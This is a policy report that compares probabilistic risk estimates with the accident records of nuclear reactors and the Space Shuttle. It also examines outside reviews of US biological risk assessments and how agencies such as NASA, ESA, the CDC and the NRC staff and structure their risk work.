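| The rate never changes, and NUREG-1150 is the starting estimate | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Safety improves steadily | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years matter most | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 |

The estimates that include Fukushima differ by a factor of about 60, although they are based on the same accidents. In the last model, an accident ten years ago counts about an eighth as much as one this year. Decades without a core melt therefore made reactors look very safe, and Fukushima then raised the estimate 44-fold. The researchers defend a large increase by arguing that Fukushima exposed a wider problem. Evidence of very high tsunamis in the area had emerged in the 1980s, and both the plant's owner and its regulator had ignored it. That is a good reason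 to think earlier estimates were too low, but reactors did not become 44 times more dangerous in a year.

There is some evidence that safety has improved. Rose and Sweeting looked at minor incidents as well as core melts, and in the larger of their two lists the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The smaller list showed no improvement. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors* cites a fivefold fall in the core damage frequency of American reactors between 1992 and 2005. But that figure comes from the industry's own risk assessments, so it cannot show that those assessments are accurate.

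Accidents may also become rarer without becoming less harmful overall. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 nuclear accidents and estimates the cost of each. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor until the late 1980s, and the typical one cost less after Three Mile Island. But the most expensive accidents became more extreme, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost since 1946.

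Raju used the accident record to test the claims for new reactors. Even allowing for up to a fiftyfold improvement in safety over the industry's history, he calculated that the chance of the EPR figure being right was at most about 1 in 100 billion. This result depends heavily on the limit of fifty, because the EPR would have to be several hundred times safer than the historical average to match Areva's figure. The calculation shows that gradual improvement cannot justify such a low estimate, but it doesn't rule out a new design that is far safer than anything before it, though no operating record supports that claim either.

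Raju also takes foreign suppliers' refusal to accept liability for accidents as a sign that they did not trust such low risk estimates themselves. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. The operator of the Kudankulam plant claimed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, at which insurance for the full amount should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year for each reactor. The refusal is suggestive at best, because a company may reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of ruin, and a future government might ignore the cap.

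### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery".

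NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% range from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate fits this record. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been less than one in a million. The managers' error is not a good argument against PRA, since, according to Bartel, NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the results were so uncertain.

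NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early Shuttle flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after the two accidents, and by the end of the programme it was almost ten times lower than at the start. Benjamin and colleagues give the reconstructed risk for the first flight as 1 in 12, while collectSPACE reported it as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was the flight on which Challenger was lost.

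Even the engineers had apparently underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not have revealed the error, since by the 3/n rule such a record is consistent with a risk of up to 1 in 8. But if the figures collectSPACE reported are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing those flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the reconstructed risk may be somewhat too high, because analysts who already know which parts failed can easily exaggerate how likely those failures were.

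The risk did not always fall. NASA changed how it applied foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank so that it could stop using Freon, and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the change raised the total risk by about 80%. Foam from the tank later fatally damaged Columbia's wing, although that piece came from a section where NASA still used foam made with Freon.

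### The first years of a new machine

Benjamin and colleagues also asked what a good PRA would have shown before Challenger. They took NASA's reconstruction and removed what the agency had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times what the PRA would have shown. The gap was similar in nuclear power, where they estimate that the risk of a core melt was four to ten times WASH-1400's figure when that study came out.

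The gap between total risk and the risk from known causes varied more among early rockets. On the first flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, the total risk was about ten times the risk from known causes, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. Delta showed almost no gap, probably because it reused technology from an earlier rocket, Thor, whose worst faults engineers had already found and fixed. The gap seems to depend heavily on how much of the rocket is new. For the vehicles compared, the total risk halved about every 40 flights.

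Cross and Vesely (2018) explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that probabilistic risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many early faults. Such estimates can be too low for a new vehicle, and aircraft makers can make the same mistake with a new component. Raju notes that Boeing estimated the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in 52,000.

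Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the total from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to cover risks that analysts have missed or underrated. This is sensible, but past programmes give only a rough guide to how large the margin should be, because the gap between their estimated risk and their accident record ranged from almost nothing to a factor of ten.

### Forecast or design tool

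Critics of PRA think these gaps are too large and too regular to be bad luck. They think the method misses unusual combinations of events and failures of the organisations that run the machine. At Three Mile Island, for example, an unauthorised maintenance procedure kept backup pumps from working, and operators then turned off other pumps that the reactor needed. WASH-1400 did not include this sequence.

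Fukushima had 13 backup generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. No competent analyst would assume complete independence, but analysts can only allow for a tsunami if someone takes the possibility seriously, and the people responsible at Fukushima had not.

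In *How safe is nuclear power*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) go further and say their results support the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that reactors cannot run without major accidents. But a rate of 1 in 3,700 shows only how often accidents have happened, not whether better management could have prevented them.

Defenders reply that critics compare PRAs with accidents the studies never covered. Wheatley and colleagues report specialists as saying that most PRAs deal only with normal operation or with faults that begin inside the plant. This explains part of the gap, but it also means nobody should present the result as the plant's total risk. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group that criticised WASH-1400, still considers that study a major achievement and calls its frequencies "more or less right", which is fair if he means within a factor of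 about four.

The stronger defence is that a PRA can find weak points even if its overall risk estimate is wrong. Hellman gives Concorde as an example. Before the fatal crash, its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with a burst tyre, which led to a ruptured tank and a fire. An analyst who listed these steps could have seen the danger without calculating the chance of a crash. But nobody did this analysis in time, so the example shows only what PRA might have achieved.

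Station blackout is a better test because regulators eventually acted on it. WASH-1400 identified the danger in 1975, and in 1988 the NRC required every American plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a set time and recover from it. The Fukushima accident later confirmed that a blackout could cause a meltdown. WASH-1400 had found a real weakness, and the 13-year delay in acting on it was more the regulator's fault than the method's.

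It is much harder to tell how far the rule reduced the risk. American power reactors have run for roughly 3,800 reactor-years since 1988 without a core melt, but by the 3/n rule this is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,270 reactor-years. *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024), a study of Fukushima, recommends also assuming that accidents may happen and preparing better ways to limit the damage and evacuate people. Such preparations are useful even if the estimated frequency is wrong.

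The Shuttle shows that the defence has limits. If the true risk before Challenger was five times what a PRA would have shown, the causes listed in the PRA would have accounted for only about a fifth of it, and NASA could have fixed them all and still left most of the risk. A ranking of repairs therefore depends on a complete list of causes almost as much as a forecast does.

The timing of a risk assessment also affects how useful it is. *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* describes using the full model to spot new risks and help managers make decisions about future missions. But it attributes much of the remaining risk to the spacecraft's basic design, which NASA was unlikely to improve significantly before the Shuttle retired.

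## Outside reviews of biological risk assessments

Nuclear engineers and NASA could eventually compare their estimates with an accident record. Bioterrorist attacks have been too rare for that, so the main check on the US government's estimates has been criticism by outside experts. Experts have also reviewed its estimates of the risks from an accidental release at an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas and from research that could make viruses more dangerous.

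### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In April 2004, a presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from their use in an attack.

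DHS borrowed the method from nuclear power and cited NUREG-1150, the nuclear regulator's study of five plants, as one of its models. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree with 17 stages, from a terrorist group's first decision to the government's response. Every choice by either side was treated as a random branch, with probabilities supplied by experts. The tree for one biological agent contained 192,928 scenarios. For each agent, the computer ran the tree 500 times with probabilities drawn from the experts' ranges.

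DHS then divided all the results by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. A score of 0.4 therefore meant that an agent accounted for 40% of the total risk, but the total could have been ten deaths a year or ten thousand. Officials could use the scores to decide which agent to tackle first, but not how much to spend.

### The 2008 review

DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. In its September 2008 report, the review committee advised the government not to base any decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

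The committee complained that parts of the assessment were unnecessarily complex. The disease models needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list. Experts had to give a range for each probability, although the committee showed that a single average would produce the same result. For example, an expert who thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30% can give 20%. The average is enough to calculate the expected number of deaths, but a range also shows how unsure the expert is.

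The committee also objected to the undisclosed constant. It said officials needed some sense of how many people might die, though it did not think anyone could predict the exact number.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee's central objection was that terrorists choose what to do after looking at the defences. Strengthening a pump does not make the valve next to it more likely to fail, but an attacker who sees that one target is well guarded may pick another. The probability of each choice therefore depends on what the defender does, and the committee concluded that this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

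Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at site A or 800 at site B, and experts estimate an 80% chance that the attacker would choose A. The government can spend its whole budget on A, which would cut deaths there by 90%, or split it between the sites, which would halve deaths at either one.

| Defence | Deaths if A is attacked | Deaths if B is attacked | Average with fixed 80/20 odds | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier site |
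|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All on A | 100 | 800 | 240 | 800 |
| Split | 500 | 400 | 480 | 500 |

With fixed odds, guarding A looks twice as good as splitting the money, but splitting is much better if the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. More accurate estimates of the 80% would not fix this, because the figure describes what the attacker would do before the government spends the money.

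Five members of the committee made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy, they argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and to the use of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the one about defences, because any single detailed scenario should have a small probability, and an event tree can still give a large total once the analyst adds up all the scenarios.

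DHS (2008) had already written a rebuttal after seeing a draft of the review. DHS argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' aims and decisions, so the probabilities reflected an intelligent adversary. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting that this was possible. But even well-informed probabilities are out of date once the defences change, unless the analysts are asked for new estimates.

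DHS had a stronger reply to the committee's proposed alternatives. Two of these models assumed an attacker who always finds the most damaging option, which DHS thought was planning for the worst case. It argued that the US government had spent a decade modelling such attacks and still could not always predict the consequences, so a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. It also argued that an analyst would need to know what the attackers believed would happen, and that there was even less data on that.

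In the example, the best defence depends on how likely the attacker is to notice the defences and respond. If that chance is q, and an attacker who does not respond keeps to the 80/20 odds, the expected deaths are:

- All on A: 240 × (1 − q) + 800 × q
- Split: 480 × (1 − q) + 500 × q

The two are equal when q is about 0.44, and above that the government should split the money. In effect, the committee argued that q is high and DHS argued that it is lower, but a tree with fixed odds sets q to zero. Including q in the model and showing officials how the answer changed with it would have been better.

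In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst assigns probabilities to an opponent's goals, resources and beliefs, and uses them to calculate how likely each action is. The National Academies judged in 2023 that the method might work for a few well-understood opponents, such as North Korea, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. They also described a related model of the Philippine government and an insurgent group on the island of Mindanao. Its builders simulated three years of moves by both sides and compared the results with what had happened. Such a check is hardly possible for bioterrorism, which produces far fewer events than an insurgency.

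### A dispute between interested parties

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The committee reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. DHS admitted one mistake but said it had not affected the results. It also pointed out that the committee's interim report had found the method mostly consistent with accepted practice. The committee said it had changed its mind after receiving the full 2006 assessment. DHS replied that its records showed that copies went to the chair and another key member in October 2006, months before the interim report came out.

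Both sides had a stake in the dispute. DHS noted that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting one of the recommended models at conferences. In its defence, DHS relied on a literature review and expert poll by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Both later joined Steven Bennett, who managed the assessment at DHS, in writing *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). Gerald Brown, a committee member, co-wrote a reply with Cox, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They argued that conventional PRA is generally unjustified for terrorism because attackers can research their options before deciding.

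The dispute shows why a government should not expect an outside review to settle a question of method. But DHS could have answered some of the criticism, for instance by publishing its constant, without persuading its critics about event trees.

### What DHS changed

In October 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". It said it had already used several of the committee's interim suggestions in the 2008 assessment and had budgeted to start work the following year on models of attackers' decisions.

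The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a second committee, called the response "incremental". DHS still intended to give terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, and the model was so complex that only Battelle could run it. The same committee thought the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art. Analysts had extensive data for those models and had tested them against real events. Poor evidence about terrorism was therefore a large part of the problem, though it does not excuse a model that outsiders could not check.

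The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs for emergencies, was meant to be one of the main users, but it declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 assessments. Its staff told the committee that they had received only a document, without the software or underlying data, so they could not test different assumptions. For example, they wanted to group together all the attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe, because the same preparations would be useful against several agents. Planning this way also helps address the adversary problem, since an attacker gains less by switching agents if one measure works against many of them. A DHS official said that other users, including the Department of Defense and the White House, were satisfied.

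Auditors then looked at whether anyone used the results. By 2012 DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). Only two of DHS's 12 response plans drew on them directly. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but they had no documents to prove it. The other three plans did not use the assessments, and the planners for two of those had not known the assessments existed.

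GAO recommended written rules on when to use the assessments. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it told GAO that it had put the rules on hold indefinitely while it developed new tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO also reported that DHS and the health department signed an agreement in 2013 to cooperate on modelling the response to such emergencies.

The rankings still affected spending. *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a government web page from 2020, describes them as a first step in deciding which threats justify buying medical countermeasures with money from a special reserve fund. DHS then models a plausible attack for the highest-ranked agents and passes its estimates to the health department.

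In 2024, the National Academies found that DHS was still using PRA for terrorism, but now tailored its assessments to each user's request. DHS said it met other agencies regularly to learn what they needed. But the review found that partner agencies either did not know about its work or dismissed it, and it was unclear how the results guided strategy across the government. Sixteen years after the first review, DHS had apparently taken the advice about serving its users more seriously than the advice about modelling attackers, though with limited success.

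### The Kansas laboratory

DHS also planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, near Long Island. The new facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among livestock. Congress told DHS to assess the risk of building at the Kansas site. It also asked the National Research Council to review the assessment, and barred DHS from committing construction money until the review was complete.

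The 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers said the risk and cost could be significantly higher, as Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported. Congress ordered a revision and a second review, and froze the money again. The revised 2012 assessment put the 50-year chance at 0.11%.

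If the years are independent, a yearly chance of p gives a 50-year chance of 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. Solving for p gives the yearly figures:

| Assessment | Chance over 50 years | Chance per year | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 70% | 2.4% | 42 years |
| 2012 | 0.11% | 0.0022% | 45,000 years |

Multiplying the yearly chance by 50 works for the 2012 figure but not for the 2010 one, where it gives about 120%. That result is an average of 1.2 outbreaks over the 50 years, though there could be none, or two or more.

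The estimated yearly risk had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Part of the fall may have been real, because the building's design had advanced. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new version a "substantial improvement" but doubted the very low probabilities. It found that DHS's contractors had been too optimistic about human error, had underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and had mishandled cases where one failure makes another more likely. The contractors had also postponed some emergency-planning questions until the laboratory was closer to opening, so the National Academies warned that some risks might never have been modelled.

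With an estimate this low, the chance that the analysis is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the 2012 calculation is badly mistaken and the 2010 figure is right. The 50-year risk is then 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 0.11% = 3.6%, or 33 times the official figure, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Both assessments also excluded terrorism and other malicious acts. This avoided the problem that had undermined the bioterrorism assessment, but it left deliberate releases by employees out of both figures.

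The first review led Congress to make DHS redo the work. The second had much less effect. Kansas's governor and two senators responded with a joint statement the day it came out, and they wanted construction to go ahead (Agri-Pulse, *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility*, 2012). Congress had frozen the money only until the review was complete, whatever it concluded. Construction went ahead, and the building formally opened in May 2023. A legislature that wants reviewers to have more influence could require the agency to answer their main objections before it can spend the money.

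### Research on dangerous viruses

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies, which could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The National Institutes of Health commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits of such research. Gryphon finished the assessment in 2016.

Gryphon could estimate relative risk by modelling how much worse an outbreak might be if a modified virus escaped from a laboratory instead of an ordinary one. It could not reliably estimate how often such accidents would happen, because there was too little data on human error in biological laboratories. Laboratories had nothing comparable to the nuclear industry's equipment test records.

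The study assessed the benefits only in words. Research may lead to a better vaccine or to earlier warning of a pandemic, but nobody could say how likely that was or how many lives it would save. Deliberate misuse was also hard to quantify, so Gryphon relied partly on past incidents. The study therefore could not subtract the risks from the benefits.

Relative risk can mislead in the same way as the scores in the bioterrorism assessment. A change to a virus that makes a pandemic ten times as likely matters little if the original chance was one in a billion per year, but a great deal if it was one in 10,000. Gryphon explained why it could not give an absolute figure, whereas DHS had calculated one and left it out.

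The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, used the study in its advice to the government. In May 2016, it concluded that only a small subset of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted a process for reviewing individual proposals before funding them, and the government lifted the pause. Reviewers had to judge, without a numerical limit, whether the potential benefits justified the risks. Outside advice shaped policy more directly here than in the other two cases, perhaps because the board turned an inconclusive analysis into a specific recommendation.

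The new process depended on someone first recognising that a proposal needed review. In January 2023, GAO criticised the health department for not setting a clear standard for that judgement. In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that covered more kinds of research and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research, directing agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed the early September deadline, leaving researchers with a suspension but no finished rules for deciding which work it covered.

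## Who does the work: staffing and structure

Every agency that analyses rare disasters has to decide how much expertise to employ and how much to buy or borrow. The Department of Homeland Security relied on a contractor for its bioterrorism model, and nobody else could run it. NASA's planetary defence office borrows nearly all its expertise, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs thousands of people.

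### NASA's planetary defence office

In May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant and one contractor, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Other NASA employees gave it part of their time. Since 2016 it had averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents, spread across seven or eight people. Its funding in fiscal 2023 was $135.5 million, or about $30 million per full-time equivalent.

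That ratio overstates the staff's workload, because $90 million went to the NEO Surveyor space telescope, which another NASA office manages. Without the telescope, the office still handled about $10 million per full-time equivalent, compared with roughly a third of a million dollars at the NRC.

The office spends most of its money on people who work elsewhere. NASA fully funds the Minor Planet Center, which the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory hosts. It also pays for the orbit specialists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs under contract, and for survey telescopes that the University of Arizona and the University of Hawai'i operate. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center models the damage an impact would do. Other researchers compete for grants every year. Even the official who runs one of these competitions is a physics professor on temporary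 assignment from the University of Southern Maine, according to her NASA staff profile, *Julie Ziffer*.

A headcount of one therefore means that hardly anyone at headquarters could plan the programme or check what the money bought, not that only one person was watching for asteroids. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) had already described this problem. At the time, the Minor Planet Center and the asteroid office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory each had six staff. One executive at headquarters, with no dedicated staff, oversaw both offices and the rest of the programme, including 64 grants, orders and contracts worth $20.5 million in fiscal 2013. Even if the executive had done nothing else, a year of about 220 working days would have allowed less than three and a half days for each award.

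A single NASA executive chose the panels that reviewed proposals, recommended the winners, monitored their work and approved requests for more money. The executive said nobody had ever overruled a recommendation. The auditors found no fraud, but they thought this arrangement made fraud and mistakes more likely. They also found weak oversight. NASA had given a survey called LINEAR $6.5 million over five years although its ability to find asteroids had declined steeply. In three other cases, NASA had used grants, mostly to run and maintain observatories, where contracts would have let it require specific results.

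The auditors recommended a formal programme and an analysis of how many staff it would need. NASA officials used this advice to justify creating the current office in January 2016. Nine years later the auditors thought the management problem "largely remains", although by then the office had run a successful deflection test and signed agreements with four federal agencies.

### An applied mission in a science directorate

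The planetary defence office belongs to NASA's Planetary Science Division, which is part of the Science Mission Directorate. In fiscal 2023 it was the smallest of the division's four offices by funding, with about 8% of the total. Planetary defence is an applied science with a practical purpose, while the other three offices do what NASA calls exploratory science, which aims to answer questions about the solar system.

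This difference put planetary defence at a disadvantage when it competed for money. Scientists tend to rank missions by what they might discover, and a survey that finds thousands of ordinary asteroids may rank poorly even if one of them is dangerous. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a 2019 National Academies report that made this point about funding. It also cites a scientific advisory group that blamed NEO Surveyor's difficulty getting selected on researchers' low opinion of applied work. Planetary scientists did not give planetary defence much weight in their ten-year plans until the 2023–2032 edition.

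The auditors relied heavily on advocates of planetary defence for this account, and any NASA programme can point to another that received more resources. But two internal studies reached similar conclusions. NASA's Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy drafted the first in July 2023, after NASA's planetary defence plan had called for an independent assessment. The draft attributed the planetary defence office's problems to its low priority, competition from high-profile Mars missions, inadequate staffing, a clash of cultures and an awkward structure. NASA never released it, because the staff who wrote it expected resistance from the science directorate and the agency's leaders. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the office that had drafted the study.

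The planetary defence office wrote the second study itself, in September 2023. It asked for a more senior rank for its head, a deputy, an executive officer, and separate people for interagency and international work. Its officials discussed the plan with the directorate in March 2024, but this had led to no changes by January 2025. One division official agreed that the job deserved a higher rank but said other posts in the directorate came first.

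The office's unusual structure also has an advantage. It manages both research and space missions without being a standard NASA programme office, so it avoids some of the usual paperwork and can move quickly. The auditors argued that this paperwork would have helped. A programme plan with milestones and costs gives a small office something to show the people who control the budget.

NASA accepted the recommendation to settle how the office should be governed, and promised to do so by 31 March 2026 and to write a long-range roadmap by March 2027. It has since advertised the post of Planetary Defense Officer in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, and called the holder the agency's "principal authority for planetary defense". NASA's *SMD Web Org Chart* (2026), dated January, still listed Kelly Fast, who had been acting in the post. Brent Barbee now holds it,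 and his title does not include "acting".

The office does not seem to have grown. An earlier version of NASA's web page *Planetary Defense Team* listed six staff and five people in liaison or support roles, and NASA now lists four of each. These figures count named people, not full-time equivalents, so the real change could be smaller. The officer still advises the head of the science directorate, so the conflict between applied and exploratory work remains. According to *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, Administrator Jared Isaacman has also merged the agency's five mission directorates into three.

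### The European office

ESA founded its Planetary Defence Office on 1 October 2018 (Rudawska, Cano and colleagues, 2019, *Planetary Defence activities at the European Space Agency*). Early on, the office had a core team of ten, according to the Planetary Society's *How the European Space Agency Does Planetary Defense*. *ESA's activities in Planetary Defence* (Koschny, 2021) lists 18 team members by name and places about half the team at the office's coordination centre near Rome, which opened five years before the office.

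The office may have grown between the two counts, but it is also hard to say who belongs to it. *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard* (Drury, Gianotto and colleagues, 2026) describes the office's alert system for asteroids about to hit Earth. Six of the paper's twelve authors list a private contractor as an affiliation alongside ESA, and two others work at the Technical University of Munich. The Italian company SpaceDyS wrote and maintains the software that calculates impact probabilities, according to *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024).

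ESA buys in about as much expertise as NASA does, but it puts many of the people in one building. Marco Fenucci, who works on orbits there, says in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026) that astronomers and mathematicians share an office and tell each other about interesting cases. A few times a year, the alert system spots a small asteroid that will hit within about two to twelve hours, and the team has to work out where. This gives them regular practice on real events, which few other catastrophic risk offices can get.

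ESA also placed its planetary defence office differently. In 2021 the office belonged to a Space Safety Office within the Directorate of Operations, alongside teams that deal with solar storms and space debris. These teams all do protective work, so planetary defence does not have to compete with Mars rovers on scientific merit. ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025) reports that member states committed €955 million to space safety over three years, 30% more than before and more than ESA had requested. This includes funding for a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029. NASA's budget request for fiscal 2026 had proposed cancelling its own Apophis mission.

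The contrast fits the idea that a protective mission does better when grouped with other protective missions, but it is only one case. European governments also had a new interest in doing without American space services, and the Apophis flyby gave them a fixed date.

### The Centers for Disease Control's forecasting centre

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much the government depended on volunteer modellers at universities. Congress provided $200 million in start-up money, and the centre planned to hire about 100 people. Its regular appropriation was then about $50 million a year.

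The centre combines both ways of obtaining expertise. Its own staff build models and explain the results to officials, who often need an answer within days. In 2023 the CDC also awarded $262.5 million over five years to 13 outside partners, mostly universities, to develop forecasting tools and try them out with health departments. That averages $52.5 million a year, about as much as the centre's regular appropriation. The in-house modellers can judge whether a university's forecast is good enough to use. NASA's lone executive in 2014 had little time to make such judgements for 64 awards.

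The centre reports to the CDC's director and cannot close a school or quarantine a traveller. Other officials decide what to do with its forecasts.

### The NRC's in-house staff

Five commissioners run the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had about 2,800 full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of about $940 million in fiscal 2024. Hundreds of employees left in 2025. The companies the NRC regulates pay most of its costs through fees, so its safety staff do not have to compete with scientific missions for money, but the companies have a strong reason to complain about how much they are charged.

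The 1974 law that created the NRC requires it to have a research office, separate from the office that licenses reactors. The research office has had roughly 200 staff in recent years. It develops the computer models and risk methods the rest of the agency uses, and it pays national laboratories for much of the detailed work. Because the NRC has its own analysts, it can challenge a reactor owner's calculation with another. Without those analysts, the gap Lochbaum found between owners' risk estimates and the NRC's would have gone unnoticed.

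The NRC also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident. Each site normally has at least two inspectors, who can enter most areas without an escort. They watch tests, read maintenance records and talk to operators. The NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. One of the main weaknesses of a PRA is that it may assume workers follow procedures that they in fact ignore. Resident inspectors can partly correct for this because they know how the plant actually runs.

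An inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to an NRC regional office. The inspector cannot shut down the reactor alone, but the NRC can order a shutdown, as it did in March 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the NRC's commissioners a second opinion. Congress made it a statutory body in 1957. The commissioners appoint up to 15 part-time members, usually senior engineers and scientists, for four-year terms. The committee normally reviews applications to build and run power reactors, along with proposed rules and the agency's research, and publishes its advice in letters to the commissioners. It cannot block a licence, but the commissioners have to explain why if they ignore its advice, and its members do not depend on the NRC's managers for their careers.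 Since 2025 the administration has sought to limit the committee to the minimum the law requires.

A regulator with a large staff and strong powers can still fail to use them. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year for inspection. The owner wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC agreed to a compromise date in February. Although the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel by the time workers found the damage, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to delay.

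### NASA's safety offices after Challenger and Columbia

NASA cannot rely on an outside regulator for its spacecraft, so it must get independent judgement from people who work for the same Administrator as the engineers they check. NASA set up its headquarters safety office for this purpose after the Challenger accident, but safety staff at its field centres still depended on the Shuttle programme for much of their funding. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 thought this dependence had left them too weak to challenge the programme's managers.

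In 2003 NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at Langley Research Center in Virginia to run independent tests and analyses. The centre has a small permanent core and assembles a team of specialists from across NASA, industry and universities for each problem. Any NASA employee can ask it to investigate something. Other agencies have used it too. In 2010, for example, the US road safety regulator asked it to find out whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate unintentionally. The centre cannot stop a launch, but it can make a problem hard to ignore.

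The second change was a separate technical authority. Programme managers are under pressure to keep to a budget and a schedule, so the Columbia board wanted them to lose the power to waive safety requirements. Under the system NASA adopted, engineering, safety and medical staff have their own chains of command. A manager needs their agreement to waive one of their requirements. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both chains, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

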